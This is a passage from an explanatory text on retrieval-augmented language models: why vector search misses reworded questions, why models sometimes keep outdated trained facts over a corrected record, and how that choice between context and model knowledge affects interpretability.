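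The search is harder to interpret than the records. In Li's tests, the search program compared vectors produced by another trained network. It was nearly perfect when a question repeated the stored wording, but its accuracy dropped to between 60% and 75% when the question was reworded. Li's own method stored each fact under several phrases and reached 96.9%, but he had to anticipate the wordings. A record can therefore be correct, readable and in a known place, but still be missing from the prompt because the search depends on learned keys that are hard to interpret.

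Even when the search succeeds, the model may not use what it finds. Suppose a museum starts closing at five instead of six, and someone corrects the record. The model may still answer "six" if its training text often gave the old time. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) reports that, in such conflicts, language models sometimes rely on their own weights and sometimes on the text they are given. "Returns what is in the record" would then accurately describe the search program but not the whole system.

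A model shouldn't always follow the record either, because retrieved text can be wrong or irrelevant. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) therefore trains the model to choose between the text and its own knowledge while it writes the answer. That choice depends on the model's ordinary weights, so researchers need the same kinds of intervention to explain it that they use on models without a separate memory.
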